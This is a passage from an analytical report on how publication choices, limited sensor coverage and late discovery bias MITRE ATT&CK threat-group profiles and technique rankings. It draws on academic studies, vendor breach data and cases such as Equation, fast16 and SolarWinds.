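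Lazarus Group, by contrast, had the longest profile of any group in version 15.1, with 92 techniques, according to *From IOCs to Group Profiles*. This does not show that it is the most capable group in the catalogue. MITRE warns that public reports often use the name for several North Korean teams, which share staff, malware and methods. The 92 techniques may therefore be the combined repertoire of several teams, none of which need know them all. The group's data destruction and thefts also make its intrusions obvious to victims, which gives investigators more cases to study.

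The length of a profile depends heavily on how many reports there are. If a group uses N techniques, and each of r reports has an independent chance p of putting any given technique into its profile, then:

expected length = N × (1 − (1 − p)^r)

With p at 25%, a group that uses 60 techniques would have 15 in its profile after one report and about 57 after ten. Real profiles probably grow more slowly, because reports on the same group often describe the same steps. Other invented figures show how different histories could produce the same short profile.

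| Reason for the short profile | Techniques used | Reports | Chance p | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few reports | 60 | 1 | 25% | 15 |
| Stealth: investigators miss most of the steps | 60 | 3 | 9% | 15 |
| Incomplete mapping: reports describe a quarter of the techniques, and MITRE enters just over a third of those | 60 | 3 | 9% | 15 |
| The group really uses few techniques | 16 | 10 | 25% | 15 |

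Stealth usually hides steps within the operations that investigators find and also reduces the number of operations they find. It can also delay the first report by years. MITRE notes that researchers first disclosed Higaisa, a group with suspected South Korean origins, in early 2019, and that it may have been active since 2009. The group could therefore have conducted espionage for ten years without a profile.

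A group may also have few reports written about it for reasons unrelated to its skill. It may attack few organisations, choose victims who keep quiet, or work in a region where security companies have few customers. One good report can then greatly expand its profile. Pennington's slides include an exercise in which trainees look for 21 examples of techniques in a report by the security company Cybereason about an operation called Cobalt Kitty. The examples cover 20 different techniques, so that report alone could supply a profile of 20 techniques.

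Incomplete mapping is the easiest of these explanations to check, because MITRE lists its sources on each group's page. An analyst can read them, look for newer reports, and add whatever is missing. Checking the page's date is not enough, because it can change when nothing has been added about the group's behaviour. In the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's comparison of versions 18 and 19, the record for Turla, a group linked to Russian intelligence, has a new modification date of January 2026, but the listed changes are an updated format number and a link that now leads to an archived copy of an old web page.

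The number of sources also helps in assessing the other explanations, though less decisively. If a dozen detailed reports from different companies all describe the same 15 techniques, the group probably has a small repertoire, at least in the operations that companies can see. If there are only one or two reports, the profile is short mostly because of limited reporting. In either case, the group may keep a separate set of methods for its most important targets.

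According to its description, Equation can rewrite the firmware of hard disks. An organisation able to do that has a large technical staff and probably many other methods, so a small repertoire is the least plausible explanation for its short record. The description doesn't show whether the cause is stealth, few reports or incomplete mapping. A security team that rehearsed an attack by Equation from the description alone would practise against zero-day exploits and altered firmware, but would have to guess how the group moves through a network once it is inside.

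## What studies of published threat reports show

Most of the reports behind ATT&CK's groups come from security companies, so the catalogue's coverage depends on what those companies choose to publish. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) studied these choices by collecting 700 public reports on targeted intrusions from 2009 to 2018. Companies that sell threat intelligence wrote 629 of them, and independent research centres wrote the other 71. The researchers wanted to know whether companies neglect attacks on civil society, including charities, activists and journalists. They have a stake in the subject, since Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates such attacks, and all three of the study's cases come from Citizen Lab reports.

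*Targeted Threats to Civil Society Dataset* (Maschmeyer, 2021) records whether each threat report mentions civil society, how prominently, and which threat group, state and victim countries it names. It includes six reports from 2010 on Aurora, a campaign famous for the theft of Google's source code. Only one of the six mentions civil society, although *Eliminating a Blind Spot* (Maschmeyer, 2018) identifies the Tibetan community as Aurora's other main target. Some of the six are about malware or servers, though, so their writers may have had little reason to discuss victims.

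### Why companies publish

A threat-intelligence company typically offers free public reports, fuller private reports for subscribers, and protection services. The free reports advertise the other two. Customers find it hard to judge how well a security product works, so a company shows its skill by publishing an analysis of a dramatic intrusion. Maschmeyer and colleagues quote Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the security company Kaspersky, who described the purpose of public reports as a publicity coup that attracts customers for the private ones. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), a conference paper on how analysts describe threat groups, mentions six-figure subscriptions to private reports.

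Security companies themselves acknowledge some of this. Check Point Research's *2025* (2026), an Israeli security company's review of the year, says that much of what the company's researchers find is left unpublished and used to improve its products. Thales' *Civil society* warns that commercial reports tend to focus on sectors that can afford to buy threat intelligence.

From public statements, earlier research and one formal interview with a company researcher, Maschmeyer and colleagues derived three criteria that make an operation more likely to get a public report:

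- Its methods are unusual, for example because it uses a zero-day exploit.
- Its victim is prominent, which from a seller's point of view largely means able to pay.
- The attacker is prominent, because analysts link it to a rival of the customers' own country, the press has covered it before, or people already see it as a national threat.

One interview is weak evidence for how an industry decides what to report. The researchers could roughly check the second and third criteria against their 700 reports by counting victims and attributions. They had no general measure of sophistication, so their evidence for the first criterion comes from the interview and the case studies.

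### What the companies left out

Of the 629 commercial reports, 82 (13%) discuss a threat to civil society. The threat is the main subject of 22, a secondary subject of 30 and mentioned only in passing in the other 30. Eight commercial reports track the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, and two of them mention civil society. By 2018 the Citizen Lab had detected the infrastructure of such spyware in 51 countries.

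The 13% figure doesn't prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all targeted intrusions hit civil society. Maschmeyer and colleagues decided in advance that a small share would confirm their hypothesis and a majority would refute it. This test is easy to pass, because even a representative set of reports would confirm the hypothesis if civil society made up a tenth of real targets. The researchers acknowledge that passing their tests doesn't rule out other explanations.

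When companies attributed an attack on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. Independent researchers named those three in six of 17 cases, and countries such as Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia in the other 11. The commercial reports mention no civil society victims in South America and only three operations in Africa, all in Egypt. The independent reports describe 12 cases in five African countries. Independent centres are also biased, because they look for attacks on civil society, but their reports show that these attacks happened and that companies seldom or never wrote about them.

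The researchers also had data from a helpline that Access Now, a digital rights group, runs for civil society. Requests for help from January 2016 to May 2018 came from a wider and more even spread of countries than the victims in commercial reports, with many in the global South. The researchers say that requests for help are hard to compare with finished investigations. People also call a helpline only if they know about it and suspect that something is wrong, so these data miss well-hidden intrusions too.

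### Three cases

The case studies come closer to showing what companies do with an operation they know about. In the first, which the Citizen Lab called Tainted Leaks, attackers altered a journalist's stolen emails before leaking them. Circumstantial evidence pointed to APT28. Civil society made up 21% of the targets in the wider phishing campaign, second only to governments at 24%. In a similar APT28 campaign that the company SecureWorks investigated, the civil society share was 36%.

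Companies published 57 reports on APT28 in the period, and 15 of them mention civil society. If a fifth of the group's targets belong to civil society, a report describing ten randomly chosen targets would have about a 90% chance of including at least one from civil society. Many reports describe a single operation or piece of malware, so 90% is too high an expectation, but 15 out of 57 still looks low.

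Only nine of the 57 reports mention phishing for passwords, although the group relied on it in both campaigns. A count of techniques in these reports would therefore understate one of the group's ordinary methods. No commercial report gives the altering of leaked documents more than a passing mention. This is consistent with neglect of civil society, but it is harder to reconcile with the first criterion, because the method was unusual and the attacker was famous.

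The second case, Spying on a Budget, was a phishing operation against Tibetan activists that cost its operators an estimated $1,000. No company reported it, even after the Citizen Lab did. Six months later, the company Recorded Future published a report on a campaign it attributed to the same actor, whose methods had by then become more sophisticated. Either the more sophisticated methods or the publicity from the Citizen Lab's report may explain why a company now covered the actor.

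The third case, Familiar Feeling, also involved Tibetan activists, and the suspect was a group that companies already tracked as Tropic Trooper or KeyBoy. Five commercial reports discuss the group, and none mentions civil society. One cites the Citizen Lab's earlier work on the group. Another lists a domain with "tibetnews" in its name among its technical evidence but describes only government and industrial targets. These two reports are the study's best evidence of reporting bias, because the companies had the information and left it out. But they are only two reports, and Maschmeyer and colleagues don't claim to know the reason for the omission.

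These omissions harm ATT&CK's group profiles and rankings more than its list of techniques. Because activists have weak defences, attackers often use simple, common methods against them, and ATT&CK already lists those methods. But if companies leave out a group's simpler attacks, its profile will make the group look more specialised and sophisticated than it is.

### How sophisticated operations can be both favoured and missing

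The published record contains few operations by top-tier states. It could still be true that companies prefer to publish sophisticated operations, because they can choose only among the operations they detect.

Published threat reports can overrepresent sophisticated operations while still omitting most of them. Suppose there are 900 simple operations and 100 sophisticated ones, and companies detect half of the simple ones (450) and 5% of the sophisticated ones (five). If they publish 15 of the simple cases and all five sophisticated ones, sophisticated operations make up a quarter of the reports but only a tenth of all operations. The other 95 sophisticated operations go unreported, and the five published ones may be unusually clumsy or unlucky.

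A preference for sophisticated cases can therefore raise the top tier's share of the record, possibly above its true share, even though the record still omits operations that nobody detected. It may also mislead readers about what the best attackers do. An analyst who sees many zero-day exploits in reports might conclude that top-tier states depend on them, when the companies chose those cases partly because they involved zero-days.

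Companies do publish reports on very advanced malware when they find it. Maschmeyer's list includes reports on Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, and on the espionage programs Flame, Gauss and Regin. Data on published reports can't show how many operations went undetected.

Oppenheimer (2024), in *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, tries to infer what undisclosed attacks are like from how long known ones took to be disclosed. He studied attacks by or against the governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The delay depended on whether the attacker was a state and on whether the attack stole information, altered it or made it unavailable. Oppenheimer argues that undisclosed attacks probably resemble those that took longest to surface, and are therefore least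 likely to be the work of non-state actors or to make systems unavailable.

This is a reasonable guess about the kind of operation that is missing, and it agrees with the long-lasting espionage intrusions in Mandiant's data. It depends on undiscovered attacks being an extreme version of slowly discovered ones. Oppenheimer uses survival models, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Those researchers know which patients are still alive when a trial ends, but nobody has a list of the attacks that are still undiscovered, so the model can be fitted only to discovered attacks. Attacks that leave no usable trace may have little in common with these.

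### Later evidence on the bias

Research since 2020 supports the general finding that reports are selective, but some details have changed. In *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, Makridis, Maschmeyer and Smeets summarise their 2024 study of which commercially reported operations get into the news. Operations that used zero-day exploits got significantly more coverage, but those attributed to Russia, China, Iran or North Korea did not. This is consistent with the earlier finding about attribution, because the study starts with operations that companies had already chosen to report. News coverage has little direct effect on ATT&CK, which takes few of its sources from the press.

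Security companies seem to pay more attention to civil society than they used to. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) cites Microsoft's finding that charities and think tanks were the second most frequent targets of state-sponsored actors in 2023, after the technology sector. It also notes that CrowdStrike listed eleven groups as potential threats to non-governmental organisations but only two that target dissidents. Check Point Research now reports on private companies that sell attack tools. Its main example is a zero-day exploit used against prominent organisations in five countries, which fits the 2020 criteria well.

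The volume of reporting also affects how much is known about an attacker. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (2026), a study of twenty years of threat reports, found a correlation of 0.93 between the amount of technical information on record and the number of reports and variety of companies behind it. Busy attackers give companies more to write about and have more chances to use different methods, so some of the correlation may reflect real differences in activity. But a correlation that strong is another reason not to treat the length of a group's profile as a measure of its skill.

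The same study found that over 30% of threat actors have a single motive and type of victim. They may be that specialised, or the companies reporting on them may have seen only one kind of victim. Someone who read only the 42 commercial reports that leave out civil society would think APT28 is more specialised than it is.

Even paying customers get incomplete information about threats. Bouwman and colleagues compared the threat indicators, such as addresses and file fingerprints, that two leading companies sold for 22 threat actors. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) describes the overlap as marginal or absent, and *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) gives it as 2.5% to 4%. The latter paper infers that paid feeds add little to public sources. If anything, a small overlap suggests the opposite,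 since each company must have had many indicators that the other lacked. Attackers change addresses more easily than methods, though, so the two companies' accounts of techniques may have overlapped much more.

### Why victims and governments keep quiet

A security company usually needs the victim's consent to publish a report on an operation, and the victim has reasons to refuse. Admitting to an intrusion can lead to lawsuits, questions from regulators and lost customers. An AI developer whose model weights were stolen would face the same pressures. Leaving out the victim's name may not help if the technical details make it easy to guess. Where the law requires a public notice, the victim can often comply by saying only what data was lost, which adds nothing to ATT&CK.

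Governments have other reasons not to publish. A detailed account of an intrusion can reveal how an agency learned about it, and the intruder may then close off that source. The agency may also want to keep watching the intruder. *Public Secrets* (2023), a study of how states handle offensive operations, found that the defending state used a public strategy in about half of cases and the attacking state in about a fifth. These figures only cover operations that somebody discovered, so the shares for all operations must be lower.

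Sometimes both attacker and victim prefer to keep an attack secret. Defense One (2017) describes how *The New York Times* came to report on alleged US cyberattacks against North Korean missiles. On the advice of James Lewis, a security-policy expert, the reporters consulted the US Director of National Intelligence before publishing. Lewis still thought it would have been better not to publish the story, unless the North Koreans already knew. A journalist with good sources can reveal such an operation, but a news story about its purpose seldom has the technical detail that ATT&CK needs.

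### Reports on Western operations

A security company's nationality affects both what it can see and what it is willing to publish. Steve Stone, a former cyber intelligence worker and then head of Rubrik Zero Labs at the security company Rubrik, told the BBC in *Why is it so rare to hear about Western cyber-attacks?* that Western companies miss Western operations because they have no customers in rival countries. He thought it likely that some companies also hold back what they know, though he had never been on a team that did. Many security companies depend on contracts with Western governments. A volunteer who helps maintain a public spreadsheet of threat groups said that Western operations also tend to be more precise and make less noise. He admits that the spreadsheet's tab for NATO countries is fairly empty.

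Yoffe, Matania and Sommer (2025), in *The rise of responsible behavior*, found that Western companies' reports on Western threat actors declined in number and depth between 2010 and 2022. They argue that companies once published such findings for business reasons and now give more weight to geopolitics. The decline could also mean that Western operators became harder to detect, which would make reports both fewer and thinner. Yoffe and colleagues support their explanation with selected cases, but the counts alone fit both explanations.

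Kaspersky, which is based in Moscow, has filled some of the gap. It published its report on Equation in 2015, according to CFR's *Equation Group*. In 2023 it announced that somebody had infected several dozen of its employees' iPhones through messages that deleted themselves. Kaspersky didn't name a culprit, but on the same day Russia's security services blamed American intelligence for a campaign against Apple devices. The NSA declined to comment. The victims were unusually skilled at finding attackers, so the case is weak evidence of how often such operations are discovered elsewhere.

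### Chinese reports on alleged US operations

Chinese companies and government bodies can see networks that Western companies mostly can't, so their reports might supply information that ATT&CK lacks. In 2022 China accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does aerospace research. In 2025 it accused the agency of intruding into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. China has an interest in embarrassing the United States, but its accusations can contain accurate technical details even if the attribution is wrong.

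There is little sign that ATT&CK records the activity alleged in either accusation as American. Equation's description names no country or victims, and MITRE lists none of the groups counted above as American. MITRE could still have used a Chinese report as evidence for a technique without attributing the activity to a group, and the group list alone wouldn't show that.

MITRE might have good reasons to leave the accusations out. It judges a source partly by its standing with other analysts, and many Western analysts distrust Chinese attributions. In February 2024 the American security company SentinelOne published a report arguing that China fails to back up its claims of Western espionage. Antiy, one of the three Chinese companies whose work SentinelOne discussed, replied with *Fight Against the Bald Eagle in the Fog*. Antiy describes the criticism as ridicule, stresses how hard it is to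 analyse operations by American intelligence, and accuses the West of exaggerating China's abilities in order to win larger budgets. Neither company is a neutral judge, because they compete in the same industry and both have governments among their likely customers.

The BBC points out that Western governments rarely publish evidence for their own accusations either. A consistent rule would accept a description of behaviour from any country if other analysts could check it against samples or logs, and would treat the attribution separately. MITRE's published criteria allow this in principle, but analysts need access to the evidence, and a Chinese victim of an American operation is unlikely to share its logs with an American organisation that runs research centres for the US government.

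More evidence of this kind may become available. Hurel's *The Challenge of Non-Western Cyber Attribution* lists China, Iran, Venezuela and Ethiopia among the states that now publicly accuse others of cyber operations. Well-documented accusations would help even defenders who have no reason to fear the NSA, because they would show some of what a top-tier state can do. They would still cover only the operations that the victims detected.

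## What sensor and incident-response data show

Security companies hold a lot of information that they never publish in reports, including alerts from products on customers' machines and files on the cases they investigate. Several organisations pool or summarise this data, and they include routine intrusions that would not be written up individually. This can correct some of the reporting bias in ATT&CK, but it does less to correct visibility bias.

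### The Sightings Ecosystem

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense collects sightings, recorded observations of a technique in sensor or incident-response data. It analysed over a million events from a 26-month period for the edition of its Sightings Ecosystem that uses ATT&CK version 14. It worked with the security companies AttackIQ and Fortinet, the Cyber Threat Alliance (through which security companies share data), the telecoms company Verizon, the hospital operator HCA Healthcare and the bank JP Morgan Chase. The events come from networks with working sensors and an owner or supplier willing to share the results, so the data probably include few organisations without security staff.

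A few techniques make up most of the sightings. The top 15 accounted for 90% of the total in the project's first edition, which covered 2019 to mid-2021, according to Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top ATT&CK Techniques* (2023). By contrast, the 19 most common techniques in Rahman and colleagues' study of threat reports accounted for 37% of uses.

Much of that difference could come from how each source counts. A threat report normally lists a technique once, however often the intruder used it, while a sensor can record an event every time. If malware on one machine runs a scheduled task every hour and the intruder copies the stored passwords once, a month of logs could hold 720 events for the first technique and one for the second, unless somebody merges the repeats. The 90% figure therefore doesn't mean that a defence against 15 techniques would stop 90% of intrusions.

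The Center acknowledges that machines generated most of the events and nobody checked them by hand, so false alarms and misses may skew the counts in unknown ways. It also acknowledges that analysts label the same behaviour differently. When an intruder with a valid account runs a program through PowerShell, one analyst may record PowerShell and another Valid Accounts. The Center recommends recording both.

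Trends are hard to interpret too. A technique can rise in the ranking because defenders have become better at detecting it, or fall because MITRE has reorganised the catalogue. Timestomp (falsifying a file's dates) was one of the top 15 techniques in the contributors' data, but MITRE now lists it under the broader technique Indicator Removal.

### Disagreement among 22 sources

Cyentia, a data-research firm, compared 22 sources from 2022 and early 2023 that gave statistics on observed techniques. It did the study for Tidal Cyber, which sells software for prioritizing ATT&CK techniques. Of the 193 enterprise techniques then in ATT&CK, only 23% appeared in five or more sources, and 36% appeared in none.

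Of the sub-techniques, 85% were missing from every source. But only 13 of the 22 sources reported sub-techniques, so this figure partly reflects how companies present their data. Several sources also published only their ten or twenty most common techniques, so a technique may be missing from those lists even if the company had seen it many times.

The sources differed a great deal in how much of ATT&CK they covered.

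| Type of source | Sources | Techniques reported | Sub-techniques reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed security services | 6 | 116 | 51 |
| Incident response | 4 | 103 | 51 |
| Sensor data from products | 5 | 56 | 24 |
| Open-source intelligence | 6 | 43 | 7 |

Service providers and incident responders often reconstruct a whole intrusion, so they find steps that a single product would not flag. Even so, few sources of any type reported Reconnaissance or Resource Development, the two tactics that cover preparation outside the victim's network.

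The three most frequent techniques in Cyentia's combined ranking are listing the accounts on a system, running commands through an interpreter such as PowerShell, and finding out who is logged in. Checking a machine's network settings, as the intruder in Robertson's training example did with ipconfig, ranks fifth. A report writer might leave out such ordinary steps.

None of those four steps is in the top ten for open-source intelligence, the source type closest to ATT&CK's own. Nine of its techniques are in no other source type's top ten. The open-source list includes logging in with valid accounts, getting in through a trusted partner, encrypting data and preventing recovery. The incident responders' top ten includes listing files, reading the Windows registry and checking network settings. Public accounts seem to concentrate on how the intruder got in and what harm they did, while responders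 also record the steps in between.

But Cyentia's categories exaggerate this contrast. Two of the six open-source reports covered only how attackers get in, so they could not have included later steps. A third covered only ransomware. Cyentia also classified the first Sightings edition as open-source, although its data came from direct observation.

The percentages in Cyentia's sources aren't comparable. One source found data encryption in 100% of its cases because it studied only ransomware. Others reported each technique's share of detections or of all techniques observed. Cyentia therefore averaged the sources' rankings, which is reasonable, but the result doesn't show how much more common one technique is than the next.

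### Threat reports compared with incidents

MITRE builds group profiles mostly from threat reports, so comparing such reports with incident records gives some idea of how the profiles might mislead. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* makes this comparison for techniques that intruders use to obtain credentials or higher privileges. Stealing credentials from LSASS memory, the method in the APT28 example, appeared in 34% of the threat intelligence and 20% of the incidents. Exploiting a software flaw to gain higher privileges appeared in 20% of the threat intelligence and 9% of the incidents.

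Both sources rank credential theft from LSASS among the most common techniques, probably because it is useful to almost any intruder. Windows depends on LSASS, and Verizon found that desktop computers are still largely vulnerable to this kind of theft. Because both criminals and spies need the technique, a defender can be fairly confident in its high rank.

The lower percentages for incidents have at least two possible explanations. Companies may choose to publish the more elaborate intrusions, or threat reports may describe more of the steps in each one. LSASS theft falls by 41% and exploitation by 55%, whereas missing detail alone should lower both by about the same proportion. The difference fits the preference for unusual methods that Maschmeyer and colleagues described, but two techniques are too few to establish that preference. Verizon also had to limit the comparison to incidents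 with enough detail to map to ATT&CK, and these may be unusual themselves.

Rankings based on group profiles also count each group once, however many victims it has. A technique that a few prolific criminals use constantly will therefore rank higher in incident data than in the profiles.

### Whether criminals dominate

Criminals make up a much larger share of incident data than of ATT&CK's group list. The table compares the earlier count of 102 ATT&CK groups with figures from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) and from Verizon. The Verizon percentages come from *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary by the security company Positive Technologies.

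| | ATT&CK count | Mandiant | Verizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | List as of February 2026 | 2025 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
| Unit | Groups | Threat clusters (sets of related activity) | Breaches with confirmed disclosure of data |
| Population sampled | Groups that MITRE documented, mostly from published reports | Targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated | Verizon's own cases, those of almost 100 contributors, and public disclosures |
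| Criminal or financially motivated | 22% | 41% | 88% |
| Espionage, or attributed to a country | 68% | 16% | 13% |

Mandiant's figures are fairer to compare with ATT&CK's, because a threat cluster is more like an ATT&CK group than a single breach is. Mandiant's 41% is well above ATT&CK's 22%, and above even the 35% ATT&CK would reach if every doubtful group were counted as criminal. The comparison isn't exact, since analysts may later merge several clusters into one group, and Mandiant's figures cover a single year while MITRE has added groups over many years. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

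Neither Mandiant's 41% nor Verizon's 88% is the true share of criminals among intruders. Verizon collects data in bulk on ransomware and public extortion campaigns, and it warns that ransomware may be overrepresented because so many samples are available. Classified breaches are less likely to be included. Ransomware gangs also invent victims to impress other criminals. Verizon estimates that only about 9% of the median gang's publicised victims paid. That is lower than it expected, so it suspects that many of the claims are false. Any invented victims that get into the data would inflate the criminal share.

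Verizon attributes close to 15% of breaches to state-affiliated attackers. That figure excludes breaches where Verizon didn't know the type of attacker, which its sample sizes imply were about one in six breaches by outsiders. Ransomware gangs usually identify themselves, so spies are probably more common among the unidentified attackers than among the identified ones.

Mandiant's data have a different bias because its clients must know or suspect they have a serious intrusion and be able to pay for an investigation. According to an article reposted on longform.social, ransomware accounted for 13% of Mandiant's investigations. Verizon found it in 48% of breaches.

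Mandiant's and Verizon's figures for espionage moved in opposite directions. Espionage groups rose from 8% of clusters in Mandiant's data in 2024 to 16% in 2025, while espionage fell from 17% of breaches in Verizon's 2025 edition to 13% in the next. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that Verizon attributed the earlier increase in espionage mainly to public cases. A year-on-year change in either dataset may therefore reflect which cases the company learned about rather than a change in espionage activity.

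### How long intruders stay hidden

The median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Victims discovered 52% of the intrusions themselves. They learned of another 34% from an outside organisation and the remaining 14% from the attacker.

Mandiant attributes the longer median dwell time largely to espionage and to North Koreans who obtained IT jobs under false identities, two groups of cases with the same long median. Defenders getting better at finding old espionage operations could also raise the overall median, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that defences got worse.

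Long intrusions also leave gaps in the case files. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders install on network appliances, lasted 393 days on average. Organisations commonly delete their logs after 90 days, so the record of how the intruder got in is usually gone before investigators arrive. Without that record, a case adds nothing to the statistics on initial access, though it still counts as a long intrusion. Some intruders also clear logs or disguise changes to files, which can prevent investigators from determining what the intruders stole.

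### What more data can and cannot correct

Pooled data usefully correct published reports on how often common intrusions happen and which methods they involve. They include the ordinary steps that report writers omit and give more weight to intruders who attack more often. Verizon's data cover over 22,000 breaches, so the random error in its overall percentages is less than one percentage point. As Verizon points out, that margin doesn't cover bias in which breaches reach the company. But a hospital or bank similar to the contributors probably faces many of the same criminals, and can use the rankings to decide which well-known techniques to address first.

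An organisation worried mainly about top-tier states can't easily separate those states' techniques from those of criminals. Cyentia found three sources that gave separate figures for ransomware techniques, but none for any other major category of attacker.

Espionage groups also target systems that sensors don't cover. Many companies rely on endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity on laptops and servers. It generally can't run on network appliances or on hypervisors, the systems that run many virtual machines on one physical server. Mandiant describes intruders who copied a virtual machine's disk through the hypervisor and extracted its password database. They never logged in to the virtual machine, so EDR software there had nothing to record. Mobile devices are another gap, since none of Cyentia's sources reported techniques against them.

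Even where sensors work, intruders can also go unnoticed by living off the land, using the victim's own legitimate tools and accounts instead of malware. In breaches that Verizon classifies as System Intrusion, use of legitimate remote-management software rose 240% in a year, while use of backdoors and similar malware fell 27%. A sensor may record a session that uses this software, but it can look like an administrator's normal work.

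Data from outside the victim's network may show some of what these sensors miss. Verizon's report includes an analysis of 793 attackers that the AI company Anthropic acted against for misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. These data cover some attack preparation, such as writing malware. The median attacker sought help with about 15 ATT&CK techniques. Under 2.5% of the observations involved rare techniques, which Verizon defined as those that at most one program in ATT&CK's software list is known to use.

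This is weak evidence about top-tier states, because the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught, and a state with its own models could avoid using Anthropic's. Anthropic also sorted the activity into ATT&CK's existing techniques, so the results could not have revealed a method that ATT&CK lacks. The Sightings Ecosystem and the rankings that Cyentia compared have the same limitation. An analyst who found a new method in the underlying logs would have to describe it separately from the technique counts.

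## What state operations exposed late show

Threat reports, sensor data and case files leave out operations that nobody has noticed. Some of these operations surface years later, and researchers can then see what the record was missing. If an operation began in 2019 and became public in 2023, ATT&CK would not have included it in 2021.

The table below covers six such cases. Researchers or governments have linked four of them to particular states. Nobody has firmly attributed fast16 or Operation Triangulation, but both required resources that few organisations other than states have. Fast16 is a sabotage program whose name appeared in a leak by the Shadow Brokers, an unidentified group that published tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA). SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) is the first public explanation of what the program did.

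| Case | Earliest known activity | Exposure | Time hidden | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | 2001, perhaps 1996 | February 2015 | 14 to 19 years | Researchers came across it while studying other malware |
| fast16 | 2005 | Name leaked in April 2017, purpose explained in April 2026 | Almost 12 years to the leak, almost 21 to the explanation | A leak, then a search through old malware |
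| SolarWinds | March 2020 | December 2020 | 9 months | A security company investigated its own breach |
| Operation Triangulation | 2019 | June 2023 | About 4 years | A security company noticed odd traffic from its employees' phones |
| Volt Typhoon | Early 2019 or before | Group named in May 2023, oldest footholds disclosed in February 2024 | About 4 years to the naming, at least 5 in some networks | Microsoft and several governments disclosed it |
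| BRICKSTORM | 2023 | Malware first observed in April 2024, wider campaign reported in September 2025 | 393 days in the average intrusion | Incident responders found it in victims' networks |

The dates mark different kinds of events. The 1996 date for Equation is when some of its servers were registered, and Kaspersky dates the registration of what was probably the main server to August 2001. For fast16, the only early dates are when its developers built the files. Its driver can't run on Windows 7 or later, so the operation had probably ended long before anybody leaked the name. The program stayed unexplained for 21 years, but it may have been in use for only part of that time.

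The nine-month figure for SolarWinds covers only the malicious software update. The same intruders had broken into at least one think tank by late 2019, according to Glexia's *UNC2452*, which reproduces an ATT&CK entry under the group's earlier name.

### How the operations came to light

Kaspersky found Equation by accident while studying Regin, another espionage program, on a computer in the Middle East that four other known groups had infected. One module didn't seem to belong to any of them. The researchers looked for similar code and for other programs that used the same servers, and found a family of malware. If Equation's operators had stayed off that machine, the discovery might have come much later.

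Even then, Kaspersky thought it was probably seeing only a small part of the Equation group's activity. Its researchers had found only four major versions of DoubleFantasy, the program Equation used to check whether a victim was worth keeping, although the internal version numbers went up to 13. They counted just over 500 victims but assumed there had been tens of thousands, because the malware could delete itself.

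The developers left apparent serial numbers in the code, which allow a rough check. The number rose by 4,488 between 30 July and 16 October 2008, or about 1,700 a month. Kaspersky estimates about 2,000 infections a month, assuming the number went up by one with each infection. At either rate, the 500 known victims would represent less than ten days of infections. The number may have counted something other than infections, but the result is consistent with the missing versions.

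Kaspersky also found very few victims of Equation's most unusual method, rewriting hard disk firmware. The company suggested that the operators kept this method for their most valuable targets or for exceptional circumstances. If so, investigators had few chances to see it, even if they found many ordinary Equation infections.

The name fast16 became public in the 2017 leak, without explanation. One leaked file listed drivers that NSA operators might find on a machine they had broken into, so that they could avoid clashing with other states' operations. Some entries were instructions to treat a driver as friendly or to pull back. The entry for fast16 contained the phrase "nothing to see here".

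Around the same time, someone uploaded the program that installs the driver to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Almost a decade later, only one product flagged it, and with limited confidence. SentinelOne found the file while searching old malware, on a hunch, for Lua, an embedded scripting language that several advanced espionage programs use. The developers had by mistake left a file path in the program that contained the driver's name, which connected it to the leak.

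Fast16 was also unlikely to leave victims with anything obvious to report. It altered certain engineering and physics programs as the computer loaded them, so they gave slightly wrong results. It also spread to other machines on the network, so a second calculation was more likely to repeat the error. Unless an operator overrode the check, it wouldn't spread from a machine that had any of a list of security products, so it avoided the computers most likely to produce a sighting.

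The leak suggests that at least one government knew about fast16 well before the public did. If another state built it, the NSA had learned enough to tell its operators to leave it alone. *Fast16* (Paganini, 2026) says some evidence suggests that the United States built it, in which case the NSA may have been protecting an American operation. In either case, secrecy as well as a lack of detection contributed to the gap in the public record.

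Two of the other operations were discovered because they reached security companies. One was Operation Triangulation, the campaign against Kaspersky employees' iPhones. Kaspersky noticed suspicious traffic from several phones while monitoring its Wi-Fi network for mobile devices. Nobody can inspect a modern iPhone from the inside, so the researchers made backups and searched them for traces. Schneier (2023), in *Operation Triangulation*, quotes their finding that the oldest traces dated from 2019 and that the attack was still going on.

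In the SolarWinds operation, Russian intelligence hid malware in an update to widely used network-management software. FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, discovered the malware in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. By then the update had been circulating for nine months.

The SolarWinds intruders left traces that other victims could in principle have found. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study SolarWinds* (2025) reconstructs the attack from the perspective of a US energy provider that downloaded the update in March 2020. It identifies 18 techniques and 243 observables, events or changes that a defender might have been able to notice. But the intruders followed up in only a few victims' networks, so most victims had much less evidence to find. Where they did follow up, they installed other malware, partly to keep defenders from finding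 the original implant.

Governments played a larger part in exposing Volt Typhoon, a group they link to China. Microsoft and the Five Eyes governments named it in May 2023. CISA (2024) and partner agencies then reported signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Paganini (2024), in *China-linked APT Volt Typhoon remained undetected for years in US infrastructure*, dates the group's activity to at least mid-2021, but the five-year finding moves the start back to early 2019 or before. Investigators may still be finding a group's older intrusions years after naming it.

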